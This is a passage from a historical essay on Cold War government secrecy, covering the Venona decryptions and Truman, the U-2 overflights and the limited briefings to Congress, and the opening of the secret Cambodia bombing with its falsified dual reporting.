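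Accounts of what Weisband told the KGB are partly guesswork. He always denied spying, and the government never prosecuted him for it, though he spent a year in prison for skipping a grand jury hearing. Benson and Warner think that his early reports were sketchy, and that by 1947 he could have told the KGB that the Americans were reading its messages.

Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer and Soviet agent, came to Washington in the autumn of 1949 to handle liaison with American intelligence, and he regularly received the translations. He could tell Moscow what the Americans had read, whereas Weisband could report only that the program existed and roughly how it was going. By late September 1949 Philby knew that the Americans and British had identified Fuchs. In October, by various accounts, Moscow began advising Americans who had dealt with Fuchs that they might have to flee through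 Mexico. Morris and Lona Cohen, who had worked for the KGB, escaped, but Fuchs did not. The KGB had to be careful about whom it rescued, because a string of well-timed escapes would have cast suspicion on Philby.

Moscow could change its ciphers to protect future messages, but it couldn't take back the readable telegrams already in American files, so the date of the change hardly matters for Venona. Sources disagree on when the sweeping change that Western intelligence called Black Friday took place. Coldspur's *Inkblots and Bullet Holes*, an essay on a researcher's blog, dates it to 29 October 1948. Benson (1995), the main volume of the NSA's history, dates it to 20 December 1949 and treats the story that the Americans read Soviet diplomatic traffic until that day and then lost it as a legend.

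Moscow could presumably work out from its own records which pads had duplicate pages, and so which telegrams were at risk. Those records would not have shown which telegrams the Americans had copied or matched, or how much of them Gardner had understood. The codebreakers failed to read some passages in 37 years of work. In terms of the four levels of knowledge, Moscow knew that Venona existed, what it was for and probably how it worked, but it knew about the program's progress only from Philby's samples.

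### Who was told at home

Clarke brought in the FBI in September 1947, when he asked its liaison officer for a list of Soviet cover names and hinted at the reason. Probably in 1948, he sent Oliver Kirby, who ran the Russian section, to ask General Omar Bradley, the Army's chief of staff, who else should know. Bradley told Kirby to keep the material within Army intelligence and the FBI.

The CIA received very little Venona material before 1953. In October 1948 a joint unit of Navy, Army and CIA officers received eleven of Gardner's summaries. When the unit asked for more, Clarke replied that further reports were unlikely. The CIA had no formal briefing until August 1952 and no translations until 1953. The journalist Thomas Powers, reviewing Moynihan's book on secrecy in The New York Review of Books, wrote that Philby knew about Venona before the CIA did. He was right about the translations,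 but a few CIA officers had seen the summaries a year before Philby arrived.

The CIA was shut out because the cables showed that many Soviet agents had infiltrated its wartime predecessor, the Office of Strategic Services. Even Moynihan thought this caution was appropriate.

The NSA's historian says in a footnote that Kirby and Clarke briefed at least one member of Congress and the publishers of two important newspapers about Venona. He gives no names or dates, but says that Senator Joseph McCarthy was not involved. The two publishers may have known more about Venona than the President did, and one legislator could not have done much to oversee it alone.

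### Did anyone tell Truman?

Moynihan became convinced that nobody had told Truman about Venona. In *Secrecy*, a history appended to his commission's 1997 report, he wrote that Truman appeared not to have been told. He relied on Benson and Warner, who had argued that Truman's repeated attacks on the spy charges suggested he had either never been briefed or not understood what Venona meant. In his 1998 book, also called *Secrecy*, Moynihan wrote without qualification that Truman "was never told of the Venona decryptions."

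His main document was an FBI memorandum of 18 October 1949, which recorded a conversation with Clarke. Admiral Earl Stone had just taken charge of the military's codebreaking, learned about Venona, and decided that the President and the director of the CIA should know what was in the messages. Clarke "vehemently disagreed" and took the matter to Bradley, by then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. According to Clarke, Bradley agreed with him and said he would personally take responsibility for advising the President "if the contents of any of this material so demanded."

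This is good evidence that in October 1949 the admiral in charge thought the President had not been properly informed, but poor evidence of what happened next. Bradley's words come from Clarke, who wanted the secret kept, and they left Bradley free to brief Truman whenever he liked. Truman had more than three years left in office. Powers pointed out that Bradley might have wanted to tell the President himself, might not have confided in Clarke, or might have changed his mind the same day.

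Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists found evidence in the same batch of FBI papers that complicates Moynihan's case. On 16 October 1950 an official told FBI director J. Edgar Hoover that a decoded cable had led to the identification of Harry Dexter White, a former senior Treasury official, as a Soviet spy. Hoover wrote on his copy that it would be "swell" to send the substance to Admiral Sidney Souers, Truman's intelligence adviser, for the President's information. A later memorandum confirms that the FBI sent the identification to the White House the next day "in a carefully paraphrased form".

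So a result from Venona reached the White House while Truman was President. The paraphrase almost certainly left out the codebreaking, because Hoover would not have risked his access to the cables by revealing their source. Without the source, the paraphrase would have looked like another of the accusations against White that Hoover had been sending the White House since 1945.

Michael Warner, the CIA's deputy historian and Benson's co-editor, weighed both finds in the CIA's *Did Truman Know about Venona?* (2000). He accepted that Aftergood had almost certainly shown that Venona material reached the White House, but nobody has found the message, and Warner's own search of the Truman Library in 1996 turned up no sign of the program. Souers could have told Truman when they met on 4 November 1950, but that was three days after gunmen had attacked the house where the President was living and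 three days before congressional elections, and Chinese soldiers were appearing in Korea. Warner doubted that Souers would have bothered Truman then with another cryptic report about White, and concluded that Truman probably never heard about the messages that implicated White. His guess is reasonable, but it concerns only one week and one report, and Truman could have discussed the messages with Bradley at some other time.

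Kirby remembered such conversations, and Jerrold and Leona Schecter published his account in *Sacred Secrets* (2002). The columnist Robert Novak then telephoned him and retold the account in the Washington Examiner's *The Origins of McCarthyism* (2003). In Kirby's version, Clarke saw Truman in June 1945 and told him that decoded messages revealed massive Soviet intelligence operations in the United States. Truman said it sounded "like a fairy story". Bradley later kept Truman informed, and in 1950 told him that Venona had identified White and Alger Hiss, a former State Department official. Truman was upset and feared the affair would bring down his administration.

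Kirby never discussed this with Truman, and no notes survive. White House records confirm that Clarke met Truman on 4 June 1945, but the meeting can't have gone quite as Kirby described, because Arlington Hall had not yet read any KGB messages. Gardner made out his first phrase in July 1946, and one codebreaker recalled that the Russian section learned only later that year that the KGB had sent the messages. Clarke may have told Truman that the Army was attacking Soviet codes, or passed on suspicions from other sources, and Kirby may have merged that with what became known later. In his interviews for the NSA's history, Kirby also gave the wrong year for his own meeting with Bradley, which Benson had to correct.

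The 1950 briefing is more believable, since the FBI had matched both Hiss and White to cover names by about the middle of that year. But the account of it still rests on one man's memory, half a century later, of what others had told him.

Truman's own words are consistent with his having known about the Venona cables or not. He wrote in his 1956 memoirs that the security agencies had kept the country almost free of espionage during the war. If he had been told about the cables, he might have written this to protect the secret or himself. His private remarks are harder to explain that way. In a 1953 note he called Whittaker Chambers and Elizabeth Bentley, the two former Soviet agents who had accused Hiss and White, "a crook and a louse". He seems to have really disbelieved Chambers and Bentley, because he either didn't know about the cables or didn't trust them.

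Warner's view is more likely than Kirby's, but the evidence does not support Moynihan's "never". Either way, Moscow learned of Venona before Truman. Weisband had been in the Russian section for about five months when Clarke went to the White House. The later briefings that Kirby described began in 1948, and by then Weisband could have reported that the Americans were reading KGB messages.

### Moynihan's case against the secrecy

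Moynihan thought the secrecy had badly damaged American politics. He argued that if Truman, liberals and the universities had known for certain that Soviet spies had been in the government, Democrats would not have needed to defend Hiss, and the country might have avoided the worst of McCarthyism.

The secrecy distorted what the public heard. The FBI arrested Judith Coplon, a Justice Department analyst, in 1949 on a lead from Venona, but its agents could not mention the cables at her trial. Robert Lamphere, the agent who worked with Gardner, testified that suspicion had come from a reliable "confidential informant" that was not a wiretap. The government never prosecuted Theodore Hall, the Los Alamos spy, probably because it would have had to reveal the program. Benson and Warner describe two public suspicions, both of which were correct. Anti-Communists thought that known spies were still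 at large, and critics of the loyalty investigations sensed that the government was not telling the whole truth.

It is less clear that disclosure would have prevented McCarthyism. Truman called the Hiss affair a "red herring" in August 1948, nearly two years before the FBI matched Hiss to a cover name, so a briefing on Venona could not have stopped him. McCarthy had already begun his campaign by the time the FBI made the match. Powers doubted that the cables would have silenced Hiss's defenders. Analysts judged that the agent called ALES was "probably" Hiss, and nobody could have explained in court who had written the Soviet message or how its author had got the information.

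Publication could also have hurt innocent people named in the cables, whom McCarthy would have been unlikely to distinguish from spies in 1950. The KGB gave cover names even to Roosevelt and Churchill, and Benson warned readers of his history that a name in the cables was not proof of spying.

Powers also answered the complaint that the government was hiding from Americans what Moscow already knew. He argued that Moscow knew the Americans had read some of its messages, but not how many more they might read, and that this uncertainty was worth protecting because it could make the KGB abandon agents and operations that were safe. The later history of the program supports him. The Armed Forces Security Agency, which had taken over the Army's work on the cables in 1949, suspended Weisband in May 1950, and Philby could report only the translations that existed while he had access to them. In December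 1953 American codebreakers broke into messages in a KGB codebook that the service had stopped using ten years earlier. The CIA meanwhile used the translations to check the stories of Soviet defectors, who might have adjusted their accounts if they had known what the translations contained.

But this is a reason not to publish the cables, and Truman could have known about them without Moscow learning anything. The best excuse for not telling him is that Currie had apparently leaked from inside Roosevelt's White House. That was a reason to keep the material from the President's staff, but Bradley could have told Truman privately.

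The argument for secrecy also weakens with time. Robert Louis Benson of the NSA explained that the program continued until 1980 because the FBI, the CIA and allied services were still following leads and hoped to identify more of the cover names. After it closed, the Americans read no more of the messages, and the NSA's director personally let Lamphere reveal in his 1986 memoir that Venona had identified Julius Rosenberg. Yet in March 1995 the agency's deputy director, William Crowell, was still introducing Benson's history to a "necessarily limited readership" inside the American and British intelligence services.

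By then Moynihan's commission had begun to press for the files. In July 1995 John Deutch, the director of central intelligence, released the first group of translations at a ceremony at CIA headquarters. Weisband could have told Moscow about 48 years earlier that the Americans were reading its cables. The last set of translations followed in 1996. Bentley, whose accusations the cables largely confirmed, had died in 1963 without learning that they existed.

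## The U-2 flights over the Soviet Union, 1956 to 1960

The U-2 was a light, single-engine jet with wings like a glider's, built to photograph the ground from about 70,000 feet, higher than any fighter of 1956 could reach. The CIA flew it over the Soviet Union, on and off, from July 1956 until 1 May 1960, when a Soviet missile brought one down. Moscow had needed spies to learn about the atomic bomb and Venona, but Soviet air defence crews saw many of the U-2 flights on radar. The CIA had told only four members of Congress about the flights.

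The fullest account is *The Central Intelligence Agency and Overhead Reconnaissance* (Pedlow and Welzenbach, 1992), an internal CIA history originally classified secret. It draws on the agency's files and interviews with many of the people involved. Its evidence for what Moscow knew is thinner and comes mostly from Soviet protests, American intelligence reports and the memoirs of the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev.

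### What the CIA told Eisenhower

President Dwight Eisenhower approved the U-2 project in late 1954. He feared that losing a military plane deep inside the Soviet Union could start a war, so he gave the job to the CIA, which would use unarmed aircraft and civilian pilots who had resigned from the Air Force to join. In July 1955 Eisenhower offered Moscow a legal alternative called Open Skies, under which each country would photograph the other's military sites from the air. Khrushchev rejected it almost at once.

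Eisenhower still hesitated to send the planes. The CIA helped persuade him by predicting that Soviet radar might not detect an aircraft at that height, or would at worst pick up occasional, vague signs of one. Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, added that if a U-2 came down, it would almost certainly disintegrate and kill its pilot, so the Soviets would find it hard to prove whose it was.

The prediction about radar rested on a 1952 study of Soviet sets from the Second World War and on tests in 1955 against American radars. Nobody on the American side realized that Soviet radars were better than American ones at finding high-altitude targets. The CIA's own scientific intelligence office was less hopeful. On 28 May 1956 it reported that "detection can therefore be assumed", though it doubted that the Soviets could follow the plane long enough to direct fighters against it. According to Pedlow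 and Welzenbach, this report seems to have made little impression on the people running the project. On 21 June Eisenhower's staff secretary, Colonel Andrew Goodpaster, told them that the President had approved ten days of flights.

### The first week

The day before, a U-2 had flown a trial mission over Poland and East Germany. Radar operators there picked it up but misread its altitude as 42,000 feet. Richard Bissell, who ran the project, told Eisenhower about this on 2 July. Eisenhower said it was urgent to know whether radar had tracked the latest flights over Eastern Europe, but Bissell sent the first plane into the Soviet Union before anyone knew.

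On 4 July a U-2 flew from Wiesbaden in West Germany to Leningrad to photograph the shipyards where the Soviet navy built submarines. Another went to Moscow on 5 July and photographed a bomber factory and missile plants nearby. Dulles was alarmed to hear that Bissell had begun with the two most important Soviet cities. Bissell answered that the first flight was the safest.

Eisenhower told Goodpaster on 5 July to have the operation suspended if the Soviets had "discovered or tracked" any of the flights. Goodpaster passed on a looser version, in which flights would continue at the maximum rate until the first evidence of tracking. The difference mattered because the trial flight had already shown that radar could detect a U-2. Reports on 6 July confirmed that the Soviets had detected both planes and sent fighters after them, without success, but had not tracked them consistently. Bissell sent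 three more flights on 9 and 10 July.

Analysts examining the film found tiny images of MiG-15 and MiG-17 fighters below the U-2, some climbing towards it and others flipping over and falling away. The Soviets could evidently track a U-2 well enough to attempt an interception, but their fighters could not fly high enough to reach it.

### The Soviet note and the American denial

The Soviet government protested on 10 July. The Soviet Embassy's *Soviet Note No. 23* (1956) said that on the morning of 4 July a "twin-engine medium bomber of the United States Air Force" had appeared from the American zone of West Germany, crossed East Germany and entered Soviet airspace from Poland, near Grodno. The note gave the routes of the first two flights and called both flights intentional and "conducted for the purposes of intelligence". Pedlow and Welzenbach write that the note was handed over in Moscow,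 but Washington is more likely, because the embassy addressed it to the State Department and Time's *Diplomats at Work* (1956) describes the Soviet ambassador protesting in person to the Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, Allen's brother.

The Soviet government knew about the flights and their purpose within days, but it misidentified the aircraft, a single-engine plane that belonged to the CIA. Pedlow and Welzenbach suggest that the Soviets assumed it was a reconnaissance version of the twin-engine Canberra bomber, because Britain's Royal Air Force had flown one over a Soviet missile range in 1953.

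The note also left out Moscow and Leningrad, probably because the Soviets did not know the planes had flown over them. American reports four days earlier had reached the same conclusion and found that Soviet radar coverage was weakest around those two cities. It is possible, but less likely, that the Soviets were embarrassed to admit that a foreign plane had crossed their capital.

Goodpaster telephoned Bissell on the evening of 10 July and told him to stop all overflights. Eisenhower, who had just learned that Moscow knew about the flights, then ordered that nobody mention the project "outside the Executive Branch", or inside it to anyone who did not directly need to know. This barred officials from discussing the project with Congress.

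The United States replied on 19 July, denying that any US "military planes" had flown over the Soviet Union on the days in question. This was literally true because the planes and pilots were civilian, a fact that the government's cover story hid from the public. In May the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a civilian research agency, had announced that the Air Force's weather service would fly the U-2 to study the upper atmosphere, and the CIA's unit in Germany called itself a weather reconnaissance squadron.

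Eisenhower met Allen Dulles the same day. He recalled the assurance that the Soviets would detect only a very small percentage of the flights, and said he had "lost enthusiasm" for them. He noted that if the Soviets flew over the United States, "the reaction would be drastic". He also worried that Americans would be shocked to learn that their country had violated international law. Soviet protests "were one thing", he said, but "any loss of confidence by our own people" would be quite another.

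This is unusually direct evidence of a second motive for secrecy. Eisenhower had good reasons to keep the U-2's details from Moscow, and he worried about war and foreign opinion. But he also wanted to keep Americans from learning something Moscow already knew, because they might object to it.

### What an American reader could have known

Both sides' official statements were publicly available. The State Department printed the Soviet note and its own reply in its weekly *Bulletin* on 30 July 1956, under the heading "Alleged Violations of Soviet Territory". The Soviet government had also complained to the United Nations, in its *Letter dated 12 July 1956* (1956) to the president of the Security Council.

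*Soviet Protest Rejected* (1956), a newspaper dispatch from Washington, reported that an Air Force spokesman said on 11 July, in what he called an "unofficial" statement, that no Air Force planes had flown over Soviet territory. Time reported that the planes had allegedly come from West Germany and flown as far as 214 miles into Soviet territory, some staying for more than two and a half hours.

The U-2 itself was not secret either. After one crashed on a test flight in April 1957, the *Chicago Daily Tribune* ran a headline calling it a "Super Snooper". Some people had seen it without knowing what it was. At dusk, a U-2 at 60,000 feet could still catch sunlight that no longer reached an airliner 40,000 feet below, and airline pilots reported fiery objects in the sky. Pedlow and Welzenbach attribute more than half of all UFO reports in the late 1950s and most of the 1960s to the U-2 and its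 successor. Air Force investigators checked the reports against the CIA's flight logs but could not tell the letter writers what they had seen.

A suspicious reader might have wondered why the American denial covered only military planes. But to work out the truth, he would have had to believe Moscow about the flights, disbelieve it about the aircraft, and guess that the intruder was a publicly announced weather plane. The flights were a shallow secret in Pozen's terms, because the reader knew about the accusation. But his own government had told him it was false, and few Americans in 1956 would have taken Khrushchev's word over Eisenhower's.

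### Four members of Congress

Some legislators knew about the U-2 before Moscow did. On 24 February 1956, more than four months before the first flight over the Soviet Union, Allen Dulles described the project, then code-named AQUATONE, to Senators Richard Russell and Leverett Saltonstall of the Armed Services Committee. When he asked whether he should tell anyone in the House, they recommended the senior members of its Appropriations Committee, so he later briefed Clarence Cannon and John Taber. In 1945, War Department officials in Taber's office had declined to explain another secret program, the atomic bomb project.

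Until May 1960, those four men were the only members of Congress who had been officially told about the U-2 program. The House Armed Services Committee and its subcommittee responsible for the CIA were not briefed until after the Soviets had shot down a U-2. Russell and Saltonstall therefore learned of the program about four months before the Soviets did, and the House committee learned of it at least 46 months after the Soviets.

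The Turkish Prime Minister, Adnan Menderes, was better informed about the program than the House Armed Services Committee. On 1 May 1956 an American diplomat told him that the United States wanted to operate from Turkey with an aircraft that could fly 10,000 feet higher than any Soviet plane, and Menderes agreed immediately. Eisenhower also accepted advice to tell the West German Chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, about flights over the Soviet Union from German bases before they began. The CIA needed airfields in both leaders' countries but needed nothing comparable from the committee.

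Many members of Congress made public statements about the affair in May 1960, and these showed how much members differed in what they knew. The CIA's *Book II Congressional Reactions* (1960) collects these statements. Cannon, who spoke in the House on 10 May, had known about the U-2 for about four years. A day earlier, Chester Bowles, a representative from Connecticut, had stated that he had no more information about the intelligence side of the case "than does any other American citizen".

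In *Statement by Mr. Allen W. Dulles to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee*, Dulles (1960) told the senators that the CIA had used information from the U-2, without naming the source, in its regular estimates of the Soviet atomic program for another group of legislators, Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Members of that committee could use the conclusions, but they could not ask how much of the Soviet Union the cameras had covered or whether the evidence was worth the risk of getting it.

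### Arguing without the photographs

The first flights resolved a debate already under way in Congress about Soviet bomber strength. In early 1956 General Nathan Twining, the Air Force chief of staff, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the Soviet Union had more of its new Bison long-range bombers than the United States had of its new B-52s. Part of the alarm came from a 1955 Soviet air show, where ten Bisons flew past several times, circling back out of sight, and observers counted more than thirty. The Air Force came to believe that the Soviet Union had almost 100 Bisons.

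In July 1956, U-2s photographed nine long-range bomber bases, and the photographs showed no Bisons at any of them. This evidence allowed the White House to refuse the Air Force's requests for extra B-52s. In November the CIA began to give out lower figures for Bison production without saying what they were based on.

Some members of Congress suggested that the Air Force had inflated the old figures to get more money, or that the White House had ordered lower ones to save money. Their suspicion was reasonable given what they had been told. The best evidence against it was kept in a secure room at the CIA, to which many of the agency's own analysts had no access. The White House got the decision it wanted on the B-52s, but members who voted on the Air Force's budget could not tell whether the figures had been revised honestly or for political reasons.

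The argument over missiles lasted longer and was harder to settle. The Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental missile in August 1957, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In February 1959 Neil McElroy, the Secretary of Defense, told a Senate committee that the Soviets might have three times as many operational intercontinental missiles as the United States in the early 1960s. Senator Stuart Symington said the real gap would be larger. But the Soviet missile program was in trouble, and its engineers launched no intercontinental missiles from their test range at Tyuratam between late May 1958 and mid-February 1959.

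McElroy, Twining and McElroy's deputy, Donald Quarles, asked Eisenhower for more flights that month. McElroy argued that critics like Symington would never believe Allen Dulles's reassurances without something like photographs. The argument was odd because the program was secret from those critics, and photographs could not persuade Symington unless he was allowed to see them. Eisenhower replied that satellites would soon take over the reconnaissance, and agreed only that "one or two flights might possibly be permissible".

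In January 1960 Dulles, Twining and Thomas Gates, who had succeeded McElroy, gave the Senate three different figures for the number of missiles the Soviets had deployed. Dulles's figure drew on U-2 photographs, but he could not tell the senators that, and they questioned him sharply.

Secrecy caused only part of the missile controversy, since officials who could see the photographs also disagreed. In early 1960 the Air Force still held that the Soviets had deployed as many as 100 missiles, while the Army, the Navy and the CIA doubted that they had deployed any. U-2s had made only a few flights deep into the Soviet Union since 1957 and had left large areas unphotographed. A fully briefed senator would have learned that nobody had found a deployed missile outside the test range, and how much of the country remained unexamined. This would have helped him challenge the Air Force's estimate, but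 it would not have ended the dispute. The harm from secrecy is clearer in the bomber case, because there the photographs were good enough to change policy.

### Protests and silence

Khrushchev's government protested publicly about some American reconnaissance flights, protested privately about others, and said nothing about at least one. Eisenhower often responded by stopping whatever the Soviets had complained about.

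| Date | What had flown | How Moscow protested | What Eisenhower did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1956 | Air Force camera balloons | Notes and a public display in Moscow | Ended the launches |
| July 1956 | U-2s | A published note and a letter to the Security Council | Suspended overflights |
| November 1956 | A U-2, over Soviet Armenia | A secret note | Let flights over Eastern Europe continue |
| December 1956 | Three Air Force bombers, near Vladivostok | A note broadcast by Tass | Banned flights over communist countries |
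| March 1958 | A U-2, over the Soviet Far East | Diplomatic notes | Stopped overflights for 16 months |
| July 1958 | Air Force camera balloons | A note and later a public display | Ended the project |
| April 1960 | A U-2 | No protest | Let another flight go ahead |

The broadcast in December 1956, reported in *Russian Protest On Air Space Violation* (1956), concerned three RB-57D jets that had flown fast over Vladivostok. Secretary of State Dulles first thought the government would have to admit the flights and apologise. Instead, the government replied in January that the only authorised Air Force flights in the area had been "normal training activities". This was untrue, because Eisenhower had approved the mission. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the exchange about the U-2 flight of March 1958 records that American officials repeated their denial in May and told the Soviet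 Embassy they had nothing to add.

The usual explanation for Khrushchev's reticence about the U-2 is embarrassment. According to the State Department's *U-2 Overflights and the Capture of Francis Gary Powers, 1960*, the Soviets had no proof tying the flights to the United States, and publicity would have drawn attention to their failure to shoot the planes down. Allen Dulles was harsher in 1960, telling senators that Khrushchev "has never dared expose this to his own people".

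Dulles was defending his program and had reason to emphasize Soviet humiliation, but the record mostly supports him. The Soviets protested most publicly when they had physical evidence, and they twice displayed captured balloon equipment to the world's press. The Tass broadcast fits this pattern less well, since the bombers had also escaped. But a brief flight over the Pacific coast was less humiliating than a plane spending hours over the interior.

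Khrushchev had more to lose from publicity about the U-2 as he and other Soviet officials made bolder claims about their missiles from late 1957. A public complaint would have revealed that American cameras could check those claims. He also hoped for better relations with the United States. When he visited in September 1959, he discussed Soviet missiles privately with Eisenhower but did not mention the overflights. By then both governments were hiding the flights from their citizens, though they had never agreed to do so.

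### The flight of 1 May 1960

In February 1960 Eisenhower told a board of advisers that his reputation for honesty was his one great asset for the summit with Khrushchev, due to open in Paris in May. He said that if a U-2 came down during the negotiations, the Soviets could display it in Moscow and ruin his effectiveness.

In March 1960, Air Force analysts warned the CIA that a new Soviet anti-aircraft missile would probably hit a U-2 at 70,000 feet if the missile crews had enough notice. A U-2 completed its mission on 9 April, although its instruments recorded that Soviet radar had detected it early. Khrushchev later wrote that his missile crews had been "caught napping". His government did not protest, and Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, later said that this was "virtually inviting us to repeat the sortie". Eisenhower had agreed to one more flight, and he set 1 May as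 the deadline.

On the morning of May 1, 1960, Francis Gary Powers took off from Pakistan to fly across the Soviet Union to Norway. Soviet radar detected his plane before it reached the border. As many as 13 fighters tried and failed to intercept him near Tashkent. Four and a half hours into the flight, a missile exploded just behind his plane near Sverdlovsk, in the Urals. Powers parachuted out, and Soviet officials soon had him in custody.

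The CIA assumed that Powers was dead and used the cover story it had prepared in 1956. On 3 May NASA, the civilian space agency that had succeeded the aeronautics committee, announced that a weather plane was missing in Turkey after its pilot had reported trouble with his oxygen. Khrushchev told the Supreme Soviet on 5 May that his forces had brought down a spy plane, but he said nothing about the pilot. He explained in his memoirs that he wanted the Americans to keep telling their story as long as they thought Powers was dead. The State Department and NASA repeated the story on 5 May. On 7 May Khrushchev announced that Powers was alive and had confessed to spying.

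Even the officials running the program now knew less than the Soviet government. For almost a week, the Soviets knew that the American account of the flight was false and could prove it, while the officials giving that account did not know that the pilot had survived.

In June 1956 two of Eisenhower's scientific advisers, James Killian and Edwin Land, had suggested a different plan to Bissell. If a U-2 came down, the United States should say openly that it was flying over the Soviet Union "to guard against surprise attack". Bissell's staff put the idea aside for further thought but, according to Pedlow and Welzenbach, never considered it again.

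Official acknowledgement began on 7 May, 46 months after the first flight over Soviet territory, when the State Department admitted that a civilian U-2 had probably flown there to gather information but denied that Washington had authorised it. On 9 May Christian Herter, the Secretary of State, publicly acknowledged the surveillance program. Allen Dulles offered to take the blame and resign, but Eisenhower refused because he did not want to look as if he had lost control of his own administration. On 11 May Eisenhower took full responsibility for the flight. He left open whether there would be more, though on 7 May he had accepted his advisers' recommendation to end provocative intelligence operations against the Soviet Union. In Paris on 16 May Khrushchev demanded an apology. Eisenhower said that the flights had stopped but would not apologise, and the summit collapsed.

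### The Senate hears about it

Dulles appeared before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 31 May. The government released testimony by the Secretary of State, the Secretary of Defense and NASA's deputy head, but kept Dulles's statement secret. He told the committee that it was a proper body to hear information that should not be made public, and described what the flights had revealed about Soviet bombers, missiles, submarines, nuclear plants and air defences.

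Dulles also told the senators that the Soviet Union had "known a good deal about these flights for the last four years". He later described the project's security as "unique" and said that there had never been a damaging disclosure. Both claims were roughly true. The security had kept the plane's full altitude and range from being published, and no leak had stopped the program. It had also kept nearly everyone in Congress from learning about flights that, by Dulles's own account, the Soviet government already knew about.

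Eisenhower approved every mission over the Soviet Union and sometimes changed the route himself. The cover story had been designed to hide his involvement. Bowles was judging from what the government had told the public when he mistakenly complained on 9 May that the President and his administration were not in control of their own operations.

### Would acknowledgement have ended the flights?

Defenders of the secrecy can argue that the flights depended on it. As long as Washington denied them, Khrushchev could ignore them. An admission would have forced him either to retaliate or to accept publicly that Americans had a right to spy from Soviet airspace. Eisenhower's statement of 11 May 1960 put him in nearly that position, and he chose to wreck the summit. An admission would also have put pressure on allies. In July 1960, after press complaints about spy planes on Japanese territory, Japan's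 government asked the United States to remove its U-2s. NASA withdrew from the cover story that summer.

This is a strong argument against a public announcement in 1956, but the events of 1960 support it less than they seem to. Eisenhower accepted the end of the flights on 7 May, the day the State Department made its first, partial admission. He was reacting to the pilot's capture and to a missile that could reach the plane, neither of which resulted from candour. Bissell had estimated at the start that the U-2 would be safe over the Soviet Union for only about two years.

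Soviet protest notes halted the overflights in July 1956, December 1956 and March 1958, even though Washington denied the flights each time. The Soviet government therefore had more influence over how often the U-2 flew than almost anyone in Congress, which paid for the program. The House Armed Services Committee, for example, could not stop the flights because it did not know about them.

The defence also does not apply to telling more legislators in private, because a closed briefing is not an acknowledgement. Russell, Saltonstall, Cannon and Taber had known for four years without any damaging disclosure. Each extra person would have added some risk, and a leak about the plane's maximum altitude or camera quality would have helped the Soviets, who did not know everything about the aircraft. But a committee could have heard that the flights were taking place, and that they had found no Bisons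 at nine bases, without learning those technical details.

Such a committee could have questioned both the CIA's expectations of avoiding detection and the decision to keep flying. Eisenhower approved the first flights partly because the CIA had told him that the Soviets would hardly notice them. When he allowed new ones in May 1957, Bissell promised that radar-absorbing attachments would prevent most of them from being detected, but the attachments failed. In the spring of 1960, the project's planners hoped that a route from the south would escape notice, but the Soviets detected the April flight. Pedlow and Welzenbach think that by then the staff had become overconfident and should have recommended stopping. The March warning about the new missile was the best reason to stop, but only the four legislators who knew about the U-2 could have raised it before Powers took off.

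## The bombing of Cambodia, 1969 to 1973

On the night of 18 March 1969, 48 American B-52 bombers attacked a North Vietnamese base in Cambodia, which was officially neutral in the Vietnam War. Over the next 14 months the Air Force bombed six such bases in a secret campaign called Operation Menu. The North Vietnamese, as the targets, knew about the bombing from the first night, but the US government did not admit it until July 1973.

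President Richard Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, hoped to keep the bombing from Congress and the press, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Shadow War in Cambodia* (2017). The North Vietnamese were bound to notice B-52 raids, whereas the CIA had told Eisenhower that Soviet radar might miss the U-2.

### The decision to bomb

Prince Norodom Sihanouk, Cambodia's ruler, expected North Vietnam to win the war. He broke off relations with the United States in 1965 and let the North Vietnamese and the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas in South Vietnam, keep bases just inside his border. President Lyndon Johnson would not let American commanders attack the bases. In February 1969, a few weeks after Nixon took office, General Creighton Abrams, the commander in Vietnam, asked again for permission to attack them.

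The administration hoped that bombing would reduce the flow of troops and supplies into South Vietnam and push the government in Hanoi to negotiate more seriously, according to the Vietnam War Commemoration's *Operation MENU Begins*. Secretary of State William Rogers opposed the plan. Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird objected only to the secrecy. "I was all for hitting those targets in Cambodia, but I wanted it public," he said later.

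According to a State Department account that draws on notes of Kissinger's telephone calls, Kissinger told Laird on 15 March that Nixon wanted to order the raid. The next afternoon Nixon discussed it with his advisers for about two hours, although Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that the President had already decided and was pretending otherwise. That evening Kissinger told Laird that Nixon had approved the bombing, "something he cannot ever avow".

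The Air Force named the six target areas Breakfast, Lunch, Snack, Dinner, Supper and Dessert. B-52s flew 3,875 sorties (flights by a single aircraft) against them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, though other counts go as low as 3,630. The official weight of the bombs was 108,823 tons, or about 28 tons a sortie.

The Defense Department estimated that 4,247 civilians lived in the six areas. About 1,640 of them lived in Breakfast, which covered 25 square kilometres and received 228 sorties. Nobody knows how many died. In a 2001 memorandum published by The Intercept, an Air Force historian wrote that he knew of no official estimate of civilian casualties from American air operations in Cambodia between 1969 and 1973.

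### Dual reporting

The Air Force could not simply leave the raids out of its books, because it used flight reports to order fuel, bombs and spare parts. So it recorded the strikes in Cambodia as strikes in South Vietnam and kept the true record in a separate channel. A typical raid went like this:

1. Abrams requested a strike in Cambodia through private messages between senior commanders. The request went to the Pacific headquarters in Honolulu, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and Laird, and an order then went to the bomber base on Guam. Meanwhile, the usual channels carried an ordinary order to bomb a nearby target in South Vietnam.
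2. Officers on Guam briefed the bomber crews on the South Vietnamese target. The commander there told only the pilots and navigators to expect different directions in the air.
3. On the afternoon before the raid, a courier took the Cambodian coordinates in a plain envelope to Major Hal Knight, who supervised the crews of a radar station at Bien Hoa in South Vietnam.
4. That night Knight's crews guided the bombers by radar. The planes passed over or near the South Vietnamese target on their final run and dropped their bombs across the border.
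5. Knight burned every piece of paper that showed where the bombs had really fallen. He then telephoned a number in Saigon and said, "The ball game is over."
6. The official report gave the coordinates of the South Vietnamese target. The bomber crews reported their flying hours, fuel and bombs as usual, so the supply officers had accurate totals for the wrong country.

Kissinger wanted to keep even the pilots from knowing where they were, but an officer pointed out that their instruments would show them.

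The Defense Department defended this system in an August 1973 report to Congress, arguing that everyone had reported what he needed to know. It said that people with no need to know "could not perceive a difference between Menu and any other sorties." Robert Seamans, the Secretary of the Air Force, was among those considered to have no need to know.

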